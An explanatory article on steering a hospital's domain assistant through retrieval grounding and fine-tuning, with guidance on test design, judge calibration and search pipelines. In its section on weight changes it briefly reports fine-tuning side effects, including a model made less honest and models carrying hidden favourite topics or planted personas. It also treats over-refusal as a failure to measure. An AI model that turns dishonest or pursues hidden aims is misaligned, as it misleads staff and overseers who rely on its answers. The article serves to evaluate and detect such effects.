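# Retrieval grounding and fine-tuning as ways to control what a domain assistant says

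## Two ways to change what an assistant says

A domain assistant is a language model that an institution deploys to answer questions in its own field. For example, a bank might run one for its help desk, or a hospital might run one for its staff. The institution rarely trains the model from scratch. It usually pays a company for access to a general model or downloads a published one, and then has to make the model's answers suit the institution.

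Institutions mostly use two methods to control what an assistant says. With retrieval grounding, software searches the institution's documents for each question and gives the model what it finds, with an instruction to answer from it. Most of the literature calls this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) describes it as the default for companies whose assistants must answer from documents that the model's vendor never trained on. With fine-tuning, the institution trains the model further on examples of the answers it wants, which changes the model itself.

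### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The starting text, called the prompt, contains the user's question and anything the developer adds. The model computes the probabilities using numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in pretraining by running the model over an enormous body of text and adjusting them step by step to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. BERT-Large, a well-known model of the late 2010s, had 340 million weights. Guruprakash and Krithika note that some current systems have more than a trillion.

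Write x for the prompt, θ for all the weights together, and y for an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T. The model is then a probability distribution over answers:

p(y | x; θ) = p(y₁ | x; θ) × p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁; θ)

Software usually samples from this distribution, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Controlling an assistant therefore means making the answers the institution wants more likely, and the formula allows two ways to do this, changing x or changing θ.

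Retrieval grounding changes the prompt. The model computes p(y | x, D; θ), where D is the passages that the search returned, and its weights θ stay the same. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, describe this as joining two strings, the passages followed by the question. Fine-tuning replaces θ with θ + Δ, where Δ is the change from further training, so the model computes p(y | x; θ + Δ). An institution can do both at once. According to *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026), prompting searches among the behaviours that a fixed model can already produce, while fine-tuning changes which behaviours it can produce.

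Inside the model the line is less sharp than the notation suggests. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the transformer block, the component that nearly all current language models repeat many times over. In a simplified block, let a be the vector that the first half of the block passes on for some token when the passages are absent, let a + δ be the same vector when they are present, and let W be the matrix of weights that comes next. The block without the passages would give exactly the same output if its weights were W + ΔW, with

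ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, which is what the passages would have added. So a prompt has the effect of a small, temporary fine-tuning. But this ΔW differs for every token and every set of passages, the computer never actually calculates it, and, unlike the change from real fine-tuning, it does not carry over to the next user's question.

### Where the methods come from

Retrieval-augmented generation got its name from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined BART, a text generator with 400 million weights, to an index of Wikipedia in 21 million chunks of 100 words each. One version of their system averaged over the best-matching passages z, giving each a weight according to how well it fitted the question:

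p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z; θ)

They called the generator's weights its parametric memory and the index its non-parametric memory. They also fine-tuned the generator and the part of the search system that encodes the question. Ovadia and colleagues point out that later work found ready-made search components help even without this training. Today the name usually refers to systems that don't change the weights.

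Fine-tuning in general is older. The form that produced today's assistants is instruction tuning, a term from Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as plain-language instructions ("Please translate this sentence to French"), trained a model with 137 billion weights on them, and tested it on kinds of task they had left out of the training. It beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. The same training made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at the left-out tasks. About six months later, OpenAI applied the idea to what its customers typed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 first on answers that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts, and then on people's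 rankings of the model's own answers. The raters preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original with 175 billion.

Instruction tuning has since become routine, so the general model an institution starts from has usually already been fine-tuned towards aims the vendor chose. The institution then adds its own Δ on top.

### Four things to control

Suppose a hospital sets up an assistant for its doctors, nurses and administrators. The hospital wants the assistant to give correct facts. Its pharmacy committee has just lowered the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller from 4 grams to 3, and the assistant has to give the new limit from the day it takes effect. The hospital also wants replies to match its house style in form and tone, which means they should be short, give the answer in the first sentence and use generic drug names.

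The hospital also has rules of conduct. Staff must register any gift worth more than £50 from a patient or supplier, and the hospital wants the assistant to mention this whenever a gift comes up, even if the question was only how to word a thank-you letter. Lastly, the assistant should decline certain requests, such as finding a neighbour's test results or drafting a prescription for the person asking. But it should not decline too much. For example, it should answer a nurse in the emergency department who asks how much of the painkiller is toxic.

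The standard advice deals well with the dose limit and the house style. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy*, a guide for developers, recommends supplying context when the model's knowledge is missing or out of date, and working on the model itself when its format, tone or way of reasoning is inconsistent. The guide compares the first to bringing the textbook to an exam and the second to having taken six months of classes beforehand. On this view, the dose limit calls for D and the house style for Δ. Ovadia and colleagues support the advice about missing knowledge, observing that instruction tuning does not necessarily teach a model new knowledge.

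The guide's worked example supports the second half. The task was to correct errors in Icelandic sentences, and answers were scored out of 100 for overlap with the right correction. GPT-4 scored 62 with an instruction alone, 70 with three examples in the prompt and 87 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. When OpenAI then added retrieval of further examples, the score fell by four points, because the model had already learned the Icelandic it needed and the extra material in the prompt interfered. This is one task on an old model, so it illustrates the distinction but is weak evidence for it.

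The gifts rule is harder to assign to one method. It is in a policy document, so a search could supply it, but a question about a thank-you letter may not resemble that document closely enough for the search to return it. Raising the matter unasked is a habit, which suggests training, but the £50 threshold may change next year, so it probably belongs in a document. Requests that the assistant should decline pose a different difficulty, because vendors already train their models to refuse some things. The hospital inherits the vendor's limits, which may be too lax about patient records and too strict about toxic doses.

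### What an institution can do with a passage and with a weight change

If the revised dose limit is in a retrieved passage, a pharmacist can open the passage and read "3 grams", and the assistant can cite it. Someone replaces the document when the committee revises the limit again, or withdraws it if it turns out to contain an error.

Lewis and colleagues tested such a replacement. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, built an index from Wikipedia as it stood at each date, and asked the same system, without retraining it, who held each office. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders when it used the index for the matching year, but only 12% and 4% when it used the other index.

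A current document does not guarantee a current answer. In the same test, about three answers in ten were wrong even with the right index. A model can also still answer from its weights when it is given passages. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that the system answered 11.8% correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. This is useful for trivia but hazardous for the hospital, because an answer from the weights can appear beside a list of documents that do not support it. Retrieval also moves part of the risk to the search, since a model that gets the wrong passage "will faithfully quote the wrong passage", as Guruprakash and Krithika put it. Because retrieval uses storage and computing for every question, some researchers try to train retrieved knowledge into a memory that the model can use without searching. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes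 one such attempt.

An institution cannot yet inspect a weight change, Δ, the way it inspects a document. Δ is a very long list of small numbers used in computing every answer, on any subject, and it has no entry for the dose limit that a pharmacist could look up. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call such changes "not generally interpretable". They tried to make the changes easier to interpret by training a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its tuning changed. On models with a hidden favourite topic, the descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5 on average, against 1.21 for simply asking the model what it had been trained on. But an add-on trained for hidden topics was useless for summarising new knowledge, and vice versa.

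Reading the training examples is an unreliable way to predict the side effects of fine-tuning. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which fine-tuning changed behaviour far from the subject of the training data. Training on outdated bird names led a model to answer as if it lived in the 19th century. Data meant to teach business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, which was discovered only after release. When Ye and colleagues showed machine learning researchers 64 datasets, the researchers predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86%. Many of these datasets came from a deliberate search for surprising effects, so the figures can't be used to estimate how predictable the effects of a hospital's ordinary examples would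 be. They do suggest that having staff carefully reread the examples they wrote is weak protection against side effects.

The remaining option is testing. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives the old and new models the same prompts, has another model propose differences between their answers, and checks each proposal on held-out answers. In trials with 36 planted personas, the method recovered the persona every time. It can be used only after the change has been made, and it can't find differences that fall outside the range of prompts tested.

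Δ enters every computation, but the behaviour it teaches may not appear in every context. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports experiments with four behaviours and two models, in which the models were trained under a fixed context such as an assigned persona. The further that context was from the model's default persona, the less widely the learned behaviour spread. According to the paper, this pattern can be used to rank training contexts but should not be used to calculate how far a given behaviour will spread.

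The two methods also differ in who can use them. Anyone who can write a prompt can add passages to it, whereas fine-tuning requires the weights or a vendor willing to train them. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will stop remaining customers from starting new jobs on 6 January 2027; their existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. Anyone with the hardware can still fine-tune published weights, and Tessl, a software vendor, reported that Google and Amazon still offered managed fine-tuning for some Gemini and Claude models.

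### The system prompt as the baseline

Before trying either method, an institution can write what it wants in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places ahead of every conversation. The hospital's system prompt could state the house style and the gifts rule, and list the requests to decline. In the formula, the system prompt is part of x. It takes an afternoon to write and a minute to change, so retrieval and fine-tuning should be judged by how much they improve an assistant that already has a good one.

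Comparisons that skip this step overstate the benefit of the more expensive method. Ouyang and colleagues included it, and their raters preferred the large tuned model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of cases, but in 71% once GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples. *HarassGuard* (2026), a study of software that detects harassment in virtual reality, shows how much the result can depend on the task. On its first task, accuracy was 66.8% with a basic prompt, 80.9% with a prompt that gave more context, and 88.1% with a fine-tuned model prompted to reason step by step. About two thirds of the total gain therefore needed no training. On its second task, the added context did not help (48.3%) and examples in the prompt helped only somewhat (54.7%), while fine-tuning reached 65.7% with just the basic prompt.

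Prompts tend to fail when they ask for something far from the model's training. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) notes that a model's built-in tendencies are often hard to override completely by instruction. Its remedy changes the step that picks tokens, rather than the input x or the weights θ. The software compares the token probabilities under two different system prompts and exaggerates the difference.

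A fair comparison also needs a separate prompt for each model. In tests on code for hardware design, *VeriInteresting* (2026) found that strong prompting brought some general models close to fine-tuned ones, and that the prompts that worked best on a general model often made its fine-tuned version worse. If a hospital reuses its carefully written system prompt on a newly tuned model and the answers get worse, the prompt may be the cause.

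## Turning an institution's requirements into tests

The hospital needs a fixed set of questions with agreed answers to tell whether a new prompt, a search system or a round of training has improved the assistant. It should write them before it chooses a method, because a team that has already built a search system will tend to ask questions whose answers are each in a single document, which makes retrieval look better than it is. Test questions written after a team has collected training examples will tend to resemble those examples, which makes fine-tuning look better than it is.

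Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for tests based on an institution's own requirements. In *Alignment Studio*, Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues (2024) describe adapting a model to IBM's business conduct guidelines, a 46-page document containing 306 enforceable rules. They point out that general benchmarks are unlikely to cover rules like these, and that a team could begin development with the tests.

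### Writing the questions

The best starting point for tests is what staff already ask, for example in help-desk logs or the pharmacy's inbox, because real requests are messier than those a team invents from its documents. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 labelled cases from deployed chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one policy. Errors were about three times as common in those cases. The researchers then wrote 900 requests for 30 invented companies. Each request involved several rules and had versions that tested one rule at a time. Five models failed on 2% to 4% of the single-rule versions and on 16% to 49% of the combined ones. A hospital that tests its rules one by one could therefore greatly underestimate how often its assistant fails.

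Experts will disagree about some answers, so at least two should write the reference answer to each question separately and then settle their differences. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, tested a university assistant that answers questions about postponing exams. All three of their raters agreed on whether an answer kept to the documents in 90% of cases, but on whether it was right in only 56%. If the hospital's pharmacists can't agree on an answer, the policy may need clarifying before anyone tests an assistant on it.

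A test set written entirely from the documents will contain only questions that the documents can answer. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, acknowledge that their test of 7,929 questions on UK public health guidance has this limitation. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, show one way to write unanswerable questions. They froze a wiki about the video game Minecraft at 31 March 2025 and wrote 300 questions about things that only later pages describe. Each question opened with a familiar scene from the game, so the search usually returned related passages that lacked the answer. When they removed the scene, all ten models admitted ignorance more often, which suggests that questions without such context make an assistant look more careful than it is. They also discarded questions containing clues such as "new" or "recently", and asked the models every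 question without retrieval to check that they had not learned the answers in training.

A hospital could do the same with policies adopted after a given date. It should also match each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one, so that the wording doesn't reveal which questions are answerable. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 594 questions of each kind.

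Other questions should test a rule without naming it. Achintalwar and colleagues wrote short scenarios that complied with a policy, broke it, or left out a fact needed to decide. For the gifts rule, staff could ask for help with thank-you letters for a £20 box of chocolates, an £80 hamper and a present of unstated value. The assistant should mention the register for the hamper and ask about the value of the present. *Compass* (2026) builds routine and borderline requests from an organisation's lists of what it allows and forbids. The fifteen models it tested handled over 95% of the allowed requests properly but did much worse on the forbidden ones, so the hospital should score the two lists separately.

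To test for bias, the hospital can write pairs of questions that differ only in the patient's demographic group. One version might ask about pain relief after surgery for a patient called Kowalski, and the other for a patient called Clarke. Because sex or age sometimes matters medically, experts first mark the pairs that should get the same advice. The hospital needs to run each version several times, and a difference between the two versions is evidence of bias only if it is larger than the usual variation between runs of the same version.

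The team should set aside part of the finished test set and never use it for writing prompts, adjusting the search or choosing training examples. Otherwise the team will end up fitting the assistant to the test.

### Defining the measures

Correctness is the share of questions on which the answer agrees with the experts' reference answer. Faithfulness is the share of answers that say only what the supplied passages support, whether or not the passages are right. Feldman and colleagues compared each answer only with the passage from which the question came, so a statement that the model took from another retrieved page counted as unfaithful. Their best model passed on 64% of answers, but it didn't necessarily invent anything in the other 36%. They also scored whether each answer was complete, meaning that it included every key point, which helps catch assistants that stay faithful by saying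 very little.

For citations, the hospital can borrow a scheme from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. As Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, set it out, an assessor gives each citation a score s of 1 if the passage fully supports the sentence, 0.5 if it supports part of it and 0 if it supports none of it. Then

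citation precision = sum of s / number of citations

citation recall = sum of s / number of sentences

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has a citation that partly supports it, the second has one that fully supports it, and the third has none. Precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5. Irrelevant citations lower precision, and missing ones lower recall. To save labour, TREC's assessors grade only the first citation in each sentence, so precision and recall are equal whenever every sentence has a citation.

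Testing abstention requires two rates. The correct abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which the assistant admits that it lacks the answer. The attempt rate is the share of answerable questions that it tries to answer. An assistant that always says it doesn't know scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The results also depend on what counts as an admission. In the Minecraft study, one model was asked about an item added to the game after the cut-off and replied that no such item existed. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro count this as a failure because the model had no grounds for saying so. When they counted such denials as abstentions, their findings about retrieval held but some of their other findings changed. *AbstentionBench* (2025) defines abstention more broadly, to include expressing uncertainty or caveats, so its figures are not comparable with theirs.

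Rule compliance is easiest to score with what Liu and colleagues call a handling contract. For each question, experts list what the answer must include and what it must avoid. An answer fails if it omits any required item or contains any forbidden one, and the compliance rate is the share of answers that pass. Over-refusal is the share of permitted requests that the assistant declines, and its counterpart is the share of forbidden requests that it fulfils.

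An answer can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, a nurse writes that a supplier has sent her an £80 hamper, and asks for a thank-you letter and the painkiller's current daily limit. The limit is now 3 grams, but the corpus doesn't yet include the new page. The search returns the gifts policy and last year's dosing page, which gives 4 grams. Four possible answers score as follows.

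| Answer | Correct on dose | Faithful | Support from dose citation | Abstains on dose | Follows gifts rule | Over-refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 4 grams, citing last year's page; drafts the letter only | No | Yes | Full | No | No | No |
| Gives 3 grams, citing last year's page; drafts the letter and mentions the register | Yes | No | None | No | Yes | No |
| Says it has only last year's limit and can't confirm this year's; drafts the letter and mentions the register | No | Yes | No citation | Yes | Yes | No |
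| Declines to discuss medicines or gifts | No | Yes | No citation | No | No | Yes |

The hospital would probably want the third answer, although it scores zero for correctness on the dose. The second is right only because the model's training data happened to include a lower limit. Real systems show similar gaps. On questions about the exam policy itself, the assistant that Farinas and colleagues tested scored 2 out of 2 for keeping to the documents but only 1.37 for being right.

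### Comparing four versions

The hospital can now compare four versions of the assistant: the base model, the base model with retrieval, the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuned model with retrieval. All four answer the same questions, each with a system prompt written for it. The fourth version is necessary because the two effects may not add up. In OpenAI's Icelandic test, for instance, retrieval made a fine-tuned model worse. If S stands for a version's score, then

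(S_both − S_tuned) − (S_retrieval − S_base)

is the extra benefit, or harm, that retrieval brings to the tuned model compared with the base model.

Since every version answers the same questions, a comparison of two versions can ignore the questions that both get right or both get wrong. McNemar's test uses only the rest. Let b be the number that only the first version gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. If the versions were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss, and the quantity

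χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, applied the four-version design to 1,273 medical exam questions. A general model alone was right on 144 of them and a medically tuned one alone on 231, so χ² = 86²/375 ≈ 19.7, far beyond chance.

On a smaller test, the same overall gain can be convincing or not, depending on how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose a new version gets ten more questions right out of 300. If it fixed 20 and broke 10, χ² is 2.7, which could easily be luck. If it fixed 12 and broke 2, χ² is 5.8, which is less likely to be luck. Four versions allow six such comparisons on every measure, and some will look significant by chance, so the hospital should decide in advance which ones matter.

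Results on individual questions are also useful. Achintalwar and colleagues compare the tuned and untuned models' answers side by side and sort them by what they imply for training. If only the tuned model follows the rule, the training was needed. If only the untuned model does, the training data may be poor or contain conflicting aims. If both fail, the model needs more or better examples, and if both succeed, the question was too easy to show anything.

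### How many questions

If an assistant makes 15 errors in 300 questions, its measured error rate p is 5%. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/300) ≈ 0.025

so the true rate is plausibly anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%. (The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small rates, runs from about 3% to 8%.) Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

The formula fails when there are no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Instead, one can calculate how high the true error rate r could be before a perfect score became implausible. The chance of no errors in 300 questions is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. So a perfect score on 300 questions is compatible with one wrong answer in a hundred. If only 50 of the questions concern doses, a perfect score on those is compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%. The hospital should therefore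 write the most questions on the subjects where mistakes do the most harm.

These margins are calculated as if the questions were a random sample of what staff will ask. Running the same 300 questions three times isn't equivalent to testing 900 different ones, but it does show how much the scores vary between runs. Farinas and colleagues used 43 questions, and one model's scores changed by about 0.08 on their two-point scale as they varied a setting that controls randomness. Only two of the six gaps between neighbouring models in their ranking were larger than that.

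### How far to trust a model as marker

Testing four versions on 300 questions produces 1,200 answers, which experts need time to mark. Many teams have a language model mark them instead, a method called model-as-a-judge. To measure how well the model's marks agree with the experts', they often use Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

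Judges do well when the reference answer is definite. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) compared a judge with simple matching rules on 10,890 answers that were numbers, dates, names or sets. The two gave accuracy scores within a percentage point of each other on every type of answer.

Free-text advice is harder to test. Feldman and colleagues had two expert reviewers and a model judge mark the same 100 answers. On faithfulness, the judge agreed with the reviewers (κ of 0.64 and 0.71) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.60). On whether the answer conveyed the guidance accurately, the judge's κ was only 0.06 with one reviewer and 0.17 with the other, compared with 0.46 between the reviewers. Farinas and colleagues found a similar gap with GPT-5.4 as judge, with agreement of 0.40 on keeping to the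 documents and 0.14 on correctness. Newer judges may do better, but no judge can fully agree with both experts when the experts disagree.

Judges also do not err in a consistent direction. On legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge wrongly failed 10.8% of answers and wrongly passed 0.9%. In *ChronoPlay* (2025), a judge passed only 65% of the answers that experts considered correct. The judge of the university assistant was too lenient, which obscured a real difference. When Farinas and colleagues replaced the compressed model on their own server with a full-precision hosted copy, human scores for correctness rose from 1.24 to 1.43, while the judge's scores rose much less. A university relying on the judge would have underestimated how much accuracy it lost by using the cheaper set-up.

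Clear instructions help a judge a good deal. Liu and colleagues gave the same judge either the handling contract for each question or the company's whole list of policies. It agreed with human labels 80.5% of the time with the contract and 56.5% with the list. Even with the contract, it missed 30% of the errors people had found.

### Checking the judge on a marked sample

Before relying on a judge, the hospital should have experts mark a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on whether citations supported sentences. Their grades matched 56% of the time when the assessors worked from scratch and 72% when they could see the model's grade, and at least part of that increase may come from assessors deferring to the model. Human marks can also be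 wrong. Another person who re-marked 537 of the cases agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessors.

The sample yields two numbers: the share of good answers that the judge passes, q₁, and the share of bad answers that it fails, q₀. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge will pass a share

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

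θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

A judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 would score an assistant that is right 50% of the time at 60%, and one that is right 80% of the time at 78%, so a 30-point improvement would look like an 18-point one. With a judge of this quality, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 marked answers can be enough to estimate the true score to within 5 points either way, provided the sample has equal numbers of good and bad answers. A random sample from a good assistant won't have that balance. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, 200 answers will include only about ten bad ones, too few to estimate q₀ well.

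The hospital also can't assume that one pair of error rates fits all four versions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark biology answers from two small models. One model was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw scores put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 22 to 33 points behind. Fine-tuning often changes the length and style of answers, which could easily affect a judge, so experts should mark a separate sample from each version. If q₀ + q₁ − 1 is close to zero for any version, dividing by it makes the correction unreliable, and the experts will have to mark that version's answers themselves.

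## Finding the right passages

Once its test questions are ready, the hospital can build the retrieval version of the assistant. Staff choose the documents, and software splits them into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, the software searches the index, ranks the matches, removes any that are out of date or that the user may not see, and puts the best few in the prompt. If one step drops the right passage, later steps usually can't recover it.

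The hospital therefore needs to know whether the search or the model caused each wrong answer. *Agentic AutoRAG* (Strand, Jakob and colleagues, 2026) compares the retrieved passages with the text known to contain the answer. If that text is missing, the search failed. If it is there and the answer is still wrong, the model failed, and a better search won't help. To make this check possible, the experts who write the hospital's reference answers can also mark the sentence each answer comes from.

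### Choosing documents and retiring old ones

A hospital's shared drive holds approved protocols, but also drafts, old training slides and summaries that a ward wrote for itself. Ordinary search software treats them all as equally authoritative. The hospital should index only documents with an owner and formal approval, and record when each one took effect and when it stopped applying. Anyone who can edit this corpus can change the assistant's answers. If the corpus is too broad, the assistant will cite documents that no pharmacist would accept as an authority, and if it is too narrow, the assistant will fail on questions that staff answer every day from a document nobody thought to include.

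Old versions of approved documents are harder to deal with because they look right. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60, whose old and new versions are almost equally similar to a question about it. The same is true of two dosing pages, one with a 4-gram limit and the other with a 3-gram limit.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured the harm an old version of a document can do. They collected questions on which official guidance had reversed, and gave models one genuine but outdated document. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without any document, but got 74 of those wrong when given the outdated one. Retrieving the current version as well only partly solves the problem. On *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a test built from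 changes to Wikipedia, outdated passages lowered the performance of several 2024 models by at least 20% even when the current passage was also in the prompt.

The safest course is to remove the old page from the index on the day the new one takes effect. But some questions are about the past, such as what the limit was when an incident happened last March. To answer these, the hospital can keep an archive with every passage labelled by version. Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, built a system like this for software documentation. A language model works out which version a question concerns, and the software searches only that version. With the best of three models, the system answered 90 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 58 for an ordinary search. It answered all 20 questions about the content of a particular version correctly, while the ordinary search answered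 11. Software releases have clear version numbers, but a hospital may have to add them to its protocols by hand.

The date on which guidance lapsed is especially useful. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old guidance and dated the question either before or after the guidance lapsed. The models changed their answers little when the prompt gave only the dates of the document and the question. When it also gave the date the guidance lapsed, the larger models switched to the current answer almost every time.

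### Splitting documents into passages

Most systems index passages of a fixed length, typically 200 to 512 tokens according to *RAGSmith* (Kartal, Kose and colleagues, 2025). Short passages match a question more precisely, but long ones are more likely to contain the whole answer, along with irrelevant text. Neighbouring passages often overlap so that a sentence at the boundary stays whole in at least one of them. The hospital should tune passage length together with the number of passages it puts in the prompt because, as Strand and colleagues point out, shorter passages mean more are needed to carry the same evidence.

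Splitting a document into passages at the wrong points causes recognisable errors. If the adult dose limit is in one passage and the exception for liver disease is in the next, the assistant may give the limit without the exception. If a split separates the rows of a dosing table from its headings, nothing shows which drug "3 g" refers to. Splitting at section headings and keeping tables whole prevents many of these errors.

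Even a sensible passage can lose the context that identifies it. "The maximum is 3 grams in 24 hours" doesn't name the drug, so a search for the drug may miss it. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (September 2024) describes a remedy. A language model is given the whole document and one passage from it, and writes a note of 50 to 100 tokens that places the passage in the document. The software attaches this note to the passage before indexing. For the hospital, the note might read "From the adult dosing protocol for paracetamol, in force since November 2026". Anthropic estimated the cost at about $1 per million tokens of documents.

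In Anthropic's tests on code, fiction and scientific papers, the notes cut the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 results from 5.7% to 3.7%. The benefit may depend on the collection. When Kartal and colleagues tested a simpler technique, attaching document and section titles to each passage, it was part of the best design in only one of six fields.

### Searching by words and by meaning

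Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The usual formula is BM25:

BM25(d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b × L/L̄))

The sum runs over the words t in the question. For each word, f is the number of times it occurs in passage d, L is the passage's length and L̄ is the average passage length. IDF(t) is larger for rarer words, so "paracetamol" counts for more than "adult". Because f is also in the denominator, a tenth occurrence adds much less than the first. The setting k₁ controls how quickly repeated occurrences add less to the score, and b controls how much the score is reduced for long passages.

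BM25 is good at finding drug names, form numbers and error codes. It fails when the question and the document use different words, for instance when a nurse trained in the United States types "acetaminophen" and the protocol has "paracetamol".

Embedding search can bridge that gap. A separate model, which the hospital can also train on its own vocabulary, converts the question and every passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software compares the question's vector q with a passage's vector d by the cosine of the angle between them:

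cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Embedding search is weaker on exact strings, and it can rank a passage about children highly for a question about adults because the topic matches. An assistant that fails mainly on codes and form numbers probably relies too much on embeddings. If it fails when staff use their own words but succeeds when they copy the document's wording, it probably relies too much on keywords.

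Some questions need rewriting before any search. A follow-up such as "And for children?" doesn't name the drug, so many systems have a language model use the earlier conversation to turn it into a complete question. Others search with several phrasings at once. In Kartal and colleagues' experiments, searching with several phrasings was part of the best design in four of six fields, but not in medicine.

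### Merging and reranking

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. They can't simply add the scores, because BM25 has no fixed maximum and a cosine never exceeds 1. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each passage's position in the two lists:

merged score = 1/(60 + keyword rank) + 1/(60 + embedding rank)

The constant 60 is a convention. It stops a first place in one list from outweighing everything else.

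A reranker then reorders the leading candidates, using a model that processes the question and a passage together and scores how well they fit. This is usually more accurate than comparing separately computed vectors, but the reranker has to run once for every passage, so most systems use it only on a shortlist. A very small corpus doesn't need the shortlist. *Derivation Prompting* (2026) reports that in a system with fewer than a hundred passages, reranking all of them consistently beat embedding search.

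In Anthropic's tests, adding BM25 to the embedding search, with the explanatory notes included in both, cut the share of relevant documents that the search missed from 3.7% to 2.9%. Reranking the top 150 passages and keeping the best 20 cut it further, to 1.9%.

### One question, from search to prompt

Suppose a nurse asks, "What is the most paracetamol an adult can have in 24 hours?" The system will put three passages in the prompt, and the index still contains last year's dosing page. The table gives invented scores for five passages, with ranks in brackets.

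| Passage | BM25 | Cosine | Merged score | Reranker | May the nurse's prompt include it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's dosing page (4 g) | 9.1 (1) | 0.86 (1) | 0.0328 | 0.95 | No, superseded |
| Current dosing page (3 g) | 7.6 (3) | 0.84 (2) | 0.0320 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Minutes on lowering the limit | 8.4 (2) | 0.77 (4) | 0.0318 | 0.81 | No, committee members only |
| Emergency page on overdoses | 5.2 (5) | 0.79 (3) | 0.0313 | 0.42 | Yes |
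| Children's dosing page | 6.9 (4) | 0.74 (5) | 0.0310 | 0.38 | Yes |

The outdated page ranks first at every stage. It contains the words "an adult" and "in 24 hours", whereas the current page has "daily maximum (adults)". The reranker doesn't correct this, because it scores how well a passage answers the question, and the outdated page answers it fully. Without filters, the prompt would contain the outdated page, the current page and the confidential minutes. The filters replace the outdated page and the minutes with the overdose page and the children's page.

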